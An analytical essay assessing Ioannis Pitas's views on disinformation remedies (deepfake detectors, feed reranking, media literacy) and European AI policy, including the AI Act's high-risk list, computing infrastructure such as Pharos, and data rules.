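Deepfake detectors do much worse on real posts than in the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues tested detectors on material that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Openly available detectors' scores for separating fakes from genuine files were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

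*Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* reports a smaller test of public detectors on viral videos. The share of fakes that the detectors caught varied widely depending on whether the testers counted the label "Suspicious" as a detection. The testers concluded that such tools give useful signals but can't yet establish whether a viral video is authentic.

The most relevant evidence for AI4Media comes from vera.ai, a related EU project that also worked on deepfake detection. *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of tests with fact-checkers and journalists between October 2023 and July 2025. False alarms were a constant worry. The deepfake detector flagged a harmless face in the background of a video, probably because compression had distorted it. Forensic image tools flagged genuine photographs by the news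 agency AFP, including one of the actor Gérard Depardieu. The team discarded some algorithms because of these false alarms and retrained others.

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 20 are fakes, and its detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine clips. It will catch 18 fakes and raise 49 false alarms, so almost three out of four alerts will be wrong. In a war or a disputed election, somebody can also use a false alarm to dismiss real footage.

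In a survey with 72 respondents, users of vera.ai's browser plugin rated the deepfake video detector 3.22 out of 5 and the tool that extracts key frames 4.44. Teyssou and colleagues point out that such ratings measure how useful people find a tool, not how accurate it is. Still, the ratings suggest that professionals get more from software that helps them investigate than from software that gives them a probability.

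WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, argues that developers should judge detectors by how well they work across languages, cultures and technical conditions, and by whether users can understand the results. A tool that works on clear English speech may be of little use to a journalist checking a compressed voice message in another language.

### Changing feeds and teaching people

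Experiments with social media feeds give Pitas some support, though not for every change to ranking. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested the simplest change, showing the newest posts first. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users had this chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes and knowledge hardly changed.

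This result counts against the idea that ranking by engagement is the main cause of the problem. But it may not be typical, because Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation in its normal ranking for part of that period, so the normal feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

A more targeted change worked better. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who had seen fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt colder. The effect was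 small, but the intervention was also small. The study measured hostility, not belief in false claims, so it supports Pitas's claims about polarising posts more than his claims about falsehoods.

Breaking up monopolies is much harder to test. Nobody can randomly assign some countries to have smaller platforms, and many companies in a more divided market could still rank content by engagement.

Teaching has more direct evidence behind it. In *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues showed people a short list of tips for recognising false news. The tips improved how well people told mainstream from false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. They had no measurable effect in a rural part of India, where people may have needed much more than a list.

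In a trial described in *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested four months of lessons on health misinformation with about 13,500 school students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Students who were offered the lessons became better at separating true claims from false ones. The improvement was still there four months later and extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. The students' parents also improved.

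No trial has compared detectors, feeds and lessons directly. For the general public, the case for teaching looks strongest, because these researchers measured the relevant ability and found a lasting gain. Detectors serve a much smaller group of professionals and only help with manipulated media. Changes to a feed could reach everyone at once, but the wrong change can increase exposure to unreliable sources. Pitas therefore has good reason to emphasise education so strongly, although the lessons in Bihar were practical training in judging claims, which is very different from the revival of classical studies he has in mind.

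## Pitas on European AI strategy and regulation

Pitas sees better regulation as one remedy for disinformation, but since at least 2021 he has also asked how European rules affect European industry. He raised the question at the AI Mellontology symposia, a series on the future of AI.

### The AI Mellontology symposia

AUTH organised the first symposium on Zoom on 15 September 2021, with AI4Media, ELISE and AIDA as sponsors. Anyone could attend for free. The organisers wanted panellists to make short statements and then debate opposing views with the audience, the more provocative the better. AI4Media's *AI Mellontology e-Symposium 2021* (2021) gives two examples of the problems they had in mind: how to quantify knowledge, and how to build trustworthy and humanistic AI "while still advancing economic growth and competitiveness".

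A separate panel addressed this second problem by discussing how two EU laws affect growth: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act, then a five-month-old proposal. Pitas moderated the panel and spoke on it alongside a European Commission official, a law professor from Liège and a member of the project Pop AI.

For 2022 the organisers again announced a session on the AI Act, along with one on the social and legal side of recommendation systems. The symposia moved away from law only in 2023 and 2024:

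| Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Online | Disinformation, learning methods, fairness, legal personality of AI, EU law |
| September 2022 | Thessaloniki and online | The brain, cooperation between people and AI, AI degrees, recommendation systems, EU law |
| October 2023 | Amsterdam and online | Large language models and other foundation models |
| June 2024 | Thessaloniki and online | AI education |

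The series became more collaborative over time. According to the programme that Pitas (2022) circulated, a Volkswagen researcher organised the 2022 panel on the brain, and AIDA's General Assembly met on the same day. Pitas was one of seven organisers of the Amsterdam meeting, which ELLIS (2023) called the fourth in the series. Pitas (2024) called the last symposium the fifth. The numbering implies another symposium between September 2022 and October 2023, but there is little trace of one.

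In his invitation to the first symposium, Pitas (2021) promised a public "AI research white paper" based on the discussions. It was meant to guide research worldwide, particularly in AIDA and the ICT-48 projects. AI4Media's *AI Mellontology (futurology) Symposium 2022* (2022) repeated the promise in almost the same words.

The white paper does not seem to have been published. CORDIS lists nine white papers among AI4Media's results, all on what the media industry needs from AI research. DW Innovation's *AI4Media Project Publishes Seven White Papers* also covers only media use cases. Some of the symposium material may have gone into AI4Media's *Report on European AI branding and excellence spreading* (2023), which includes "AI Mellontology exercises" meant to predict where European AI research would go next.

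In June 2023 six EU networks released a joint research agenda, which served the purpose intended for the white paper. They drafted it through their own committee, not through Pitas's symposia, and updated it in July 2024 to take account of generative AI. TAILOR and ELISE led the drafting committee, and Tsalakanidou represented AI4Media on it, according to *Final report on dissemination and communication activities* (Bravo and Carola, 2024).

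There is little documentation of Pitas's case for coordinated European research. The 2023 and 2024 symposia were streamed or recorded for YouTube, but the written record is mostly programmes and invitations, which contain few of his arguments. His work for AIDA shows that he favours coordination in practice. His fullest statement on European policy seems to be a newspaper interview, in which he talks much more about goals, products and law than about linking laboratories.

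### The To Vima interview

The undated interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima must be from early 2025, since it mentions the EU's EUR 200 billion investment plan of that February and the recent success of a cheap AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Pitas ranks Europe third in AI, behind the United States and China, and thinks even second place would be a significant achievement. He blames European companies for being less innovative than American ones, and Europe in general for lacking a culture of turning research into products. He says IT companies in Greece depend too much on state contracts, and he couldn't name one significant AI application developed in the country or tailored to it.

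*Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025), by eight professors at the Technical University of Munich, also finds that Europe is slow to turn research into products. But it attributes this to fragmented funding, regulatory hurdles and poor technology transfer from universities. This explanation is more useful than "culture" because a government can change each of these things and see whether more products follow.

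Pitas's remedy is a plan with clear goals, based on what a country already does well. For Greece he suggests health, where it has strong doctors and scientists, and autonomous vehicles. He cites Turkey, which built a military drone industry at fairly low cost, and his own laboratory's drones for detecting fires and assessing floods. The drone example is sensible, though he works in that field himself.

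He also wants Greece to use its scientific talent and attract more from abroad. Workers in Greece are more likely than the global average to report AI skills, but the country loses more people with such skills than it gains, according to the OECD's *Ensuring AI technologies work for people*. Both findings are rough because they come from LinkedIn profiles. Still, they suggest that Greece's main problem is keeping its specialists, which a plan without attractive jobs would not solve.

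### Computing power

Pitas is sceptical about Pharos, the Greek "AI factory" (an EU-backed computing centre that also offers services to AI developers). He told To Vima that such centres need a lot of capital and energy, create few jobs and become obsolete within three years. He had seen no specific plan for using Pharos to create new knowledge or products, and no serious consultation with research institutions and companies. He said that it would bring some substantial benefits, but that Greece most needed "knowledge-intensive tools rather than capital-intensive ones".

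The EU has been moving towards much larger machines. Its InvestAI plan aims to mobilise EUR 200 billion, partly for four "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train the largest models. But EUR 150 billion of this is a pledge from a group of companies and investors, whose spokeswoman would say only that the main investors "stand ready", according to *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* in Communications of the ACM.

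Some researchers want to go further and build a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank behind one such proposal, argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that frontier research benefits from putting elite researchers and huge computers in one place, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. It wants the EU to create such a hub within RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, and to surround it with smaller research programmes across the continent.

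The two sides disagree mainly about how much money good AI requires, whether specialised systems have a future, and what to do about hardware that ages quickly.

Pitas's main example on cost is DeepSeek, which he thinks showed the value of inexpensive AI. Kasneci and colleagues agree, but also want far more computing power for Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, however, argues that DeepSeek's efficiency still depended on infrastructure worth billions of dollars. Both claims can be true, because DeepSeek's estimate of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of its V3 model. It left out the earlier research and failed experiments, for which a company needs a large computer of its own.

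National figures also give Pitas some support. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Communications of the ACM, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. Private AI investment that year was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, or about $2.7 billion and $0.6 billion per notable model. The comparison is crude, because most of the money was not spent on notable models and the Chinese figure leaves out heavy state investment. But it suggests that Europe could do better without matching American spending.

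The second point is harder for Pitas because he wants Europe to choose fields such as health and drones, while the Centre for Future Generations argues that this sector-by-sector approach has left Europe vulnerable. General-purpose models already do better than many specialised ones at translation, medical diagnosis and finding software bugs. If a country builds only specialised systems, a foreign general model may soon replace them. Drones are a safer choice than diagnosis software, since a better language model doesn't replace the aircraft, its sensors or the experience of flying it over a fire.

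Pitas favours building on other people's general models, and asked why Greece should create a Greek language model when it could use those of companies such as OpenAI. This would save money, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint in the same interview that the United States exploits European data through OpenAI. Greece could avoid the problem by running openly available models on its own computers, but then it would need something like Pharos.

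Pitas's three-year lifespan for hardware may be too short. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and a chip too old to train a leading model can still run a hospital's software. But if Pitas is right and a EUR 90 million computer loses all its value over three years, each year of use costs EUR 30 million, and a year spent looking for users wastes a third of the investment. This is a good argument for finding users before buying the computer, but a weaker one against buying it at all, because any rival's machine ages just as fast.

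The advocates of pooled computing accept part of this. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that RAISE's researchers start work using rented computers and smaller AI factories before the gigafactories open. In October 2025 the Commission described RAISE as a virtual institute, a model closer to the ICT-48 networks than to CERN.

Pitas is right about countries such as Greece, which cannot afford to compete in training the largest models and would gain more from using AI well. His argument does not work for Europe as a whole if Europe wants leading general-purpose models of its own, because it would need both a plan and very large computers to build them.

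### Could one court case bring down the AI Act?

Pitas told To Vima that AI must be safe and reliable, and that the American move away from regulating it could be dangerous. In his view, governments made this mistake with social media, with catastrophic results for young and vulnerable people. But he thinks GDPR and the AI Act need adjusting so that they help European science and the economy.

Pitas objects to the AI Act mainly because it rests on risk, which he calls subjective. The Act classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, but not software that recommends partners on a dating app. He expects companies to challenge such distinctions in court, and says that if the Commission loses even one case, "the AI Act will collapse". In his 2022 slides, he had already noted the great influence of dating apps on relationships and asked whether software should be allowed to decide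 whom we choose as partners.

He describes the law correctly. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and people can disagree about both. But companies and officials don't have to start from that definition in each case. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
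- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The list includes recruitment software, under employment, but not dating. A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, as software that ranks job candidates normally does.

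The EU can also correct the list without rewriting the Act. The Commission may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed, or remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the member states' governments then have a few months to object. Dating apps fall outside all eight areas, so adding them would require a new law. This supports Pitas's complaint that the list is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases, but it doesn't make the Act fragile.

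Suppose a recruitment software company did go to court. It might argue only that its own product doesn't belong on the list. If it won, that product and similar ones would be exempt from the high-risk duties, and the rest of the Act would not change.

A more ambitious company could argue that the law is invalid because it treats recruitment and dating differently. Only the EU's Court of Justice can strike down an EU law. It would ask whether the two situations are comparable and, if so, whether there is an objective reason to treat them differently. There are fairly good reasons to do so, since an applicant whom the software rejects may lose a livelihood and usually can't choose another system, while someone who dislikes a dating app can delete it. The Court also gives lawmakers wide discretion on complex technical questions.

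Even if the company won, the judges could remove the entry on recruitment and keep the rest of the Act, as long as the rest still made sense without it. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models don't depend on that entry. The Court might conceivably strike down the whole Act, as it did the Data Retention Directive in 2014. But in that case the judges objected to the law's central requirement, that telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications, which is a much bigger problem than one doubtful entry in an annex.

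Politics has threatened the Act more than the courts have. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest and changing GDPR to make it easier to train AI on personal data. It did not propose changing the list of high-risk uses. CPDP's *The AI Act*, which announced a conference panel in May 2026, noted that lawmakers elsewhere were adopting the risk-based approach even though its implementation had suffered. Pitas predicted nearly the reverse, since he considered the risk-based approach the weakest concept, yet it has spread while the timetable has slipped.

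Pitas wants the law to rest on "stable and provable principles", but he doesn't say what these would be. Kasneci and colleagues would instead review the definitions and risk levels for fast-changing areas every 18 months. Such reviews would keep the law up to date, but companies would be less sure which rules will apply when their products are ready.

His broader worry about competitiveness is now common in EU institutions. A study for the European Parliament notes growing doubts about the combined effect of the AI Act, GDPR and the EU's other digital laws. But speakers on a panel held by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 warned that the turn towards competitiveness could sacrifice human rights protections and leave existing power imbalances in place, according to Press Council's *EU’s pivot to ‘competitive’ industrial policy risks rights-based tech*. Pitas's example of social media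 supports these critics, because he blames the harm on governments that acted too late.

### Personal data

Pitas seems to have changed his mind about data. In his 2022 slides he attacked the "massive personal data collection" of online companies, accused them of cheating users by giving them free services in exchange for their data, and called market regulation too weak. In 2025 he complained to To Vima that European technology policy focused on "political correctness", citing personal data protection, and left valuable health data unused.

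The two positions are consistent if Pitas objects to who profits from the data and wants Europeans to use their own data for their own benefit. In 2022 he wanted to "protect and valorize personal data", meaning that people should keep control of their data and gain from its economic value. In 2025 he complained that American companies were profiting from European data while Europe did nothing with it.

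Some tension remains, because protection was half of his 2022 formula and is hard to dismiss as political correctness three years later. Blockchain, the technology he suggested in 2022, would also cause trouble, because a blockchain is a shared record designed to be very hard to alter, while GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased.

Federated platforms, which Kasneci and colleagues propose, are a better way to combine the two aims. Developers can use them to train a model at several sites without moving the data. Ten hospitals, for example, could each train a cancer detection model on their own scans and send only the resulting changes to a central computer, which would combine them. Such systems still need safeguards, because a trained model can sometimes reveal details of its training data.

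EU law is also moving in this direction. The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records in secure computing environments, though patients can opt out. Most of these rules apply only from 2029, so Pitas's complaint about slowness is stronger than his complaint about data protection.

### Does European coordination work?

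The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, reported on EU AI policy in May 2024. It found that coordination between the Commission and member states had little effect because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. The EU's investment targets had not changed since 2018, and the Commission did not systematically monitor the results of the AI projects it funded. These findings support Pitas's view that Europe lacks a plan. But the auditors also found that Europe was falling behind the leading countries in investment, which doesn't support the idea that money matters little.

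The OECD reviewed the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, under which the Commission and member states have tried to align their policies since 2018. On skills, 25 of the 27 governments reported 154 measures in total. Only 11 were meant to attract AI specialists from abroad, and only one of those was for people outside academia. National governments don't systematically monitor AI courses or count their graduates. The review therefore shows plenty of activity in the same general direction, but not how much of it is due to the plan or what it has achieved.

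The ICT-48 networks have a similar record. Their managers held monthly calls and worked with two newer networks to build an interactive map of European organisations working on AI, launched in November 2023. AI4Media also supplied 174 of the 595 entries in the AI-on-Demand platform's catalogue, according to Bravo and Carola. These are real products of cooperation, although the number of entries doesn't measure how many people use them. In 2025, five years after the networks began, the Centre for Future Generations still described European AI research as strong but fragmented. The networks were probably too small to change that, however well they coordinated.

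Pharos will be a more direct test of Pitas's views. The EU selected it in December 2024 as one of its first seven AI factories, with health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability as its main fields. Its organisers planned to use DAEDALUS, a new national supercomputer at Lavrio, near Athens. They chose their fields before Pitas gave his interview, but a list of fields is not yet the specific plan he asked for, which would name the hospitals and companies using the computer, the products they intend to make and who will pay for them once the hardware is out of date.
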